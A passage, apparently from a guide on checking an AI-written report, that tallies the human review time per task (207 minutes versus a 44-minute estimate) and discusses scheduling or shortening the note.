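| Opinions | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Planted errors | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Second reading | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
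| Omissions | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Corrections | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| **All tasks** | | | **207** |

That is almost three and a half hours, nearly five times the 44-minute estimate. The first reviewer does about two and a half hours of it and should probably split the work into two sessions. If a manager schedules 44 minutes, she has about half a minute per claim and would probably miss the restated revenue figure.

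If the firm can't spare the time, it can ask the model for a shorter note. Each of the 80 claims takes about a minute and a half on first reading, so dropping 30 that don't affect the recommendation, and that clients may not miss, would save about 45 minutes.
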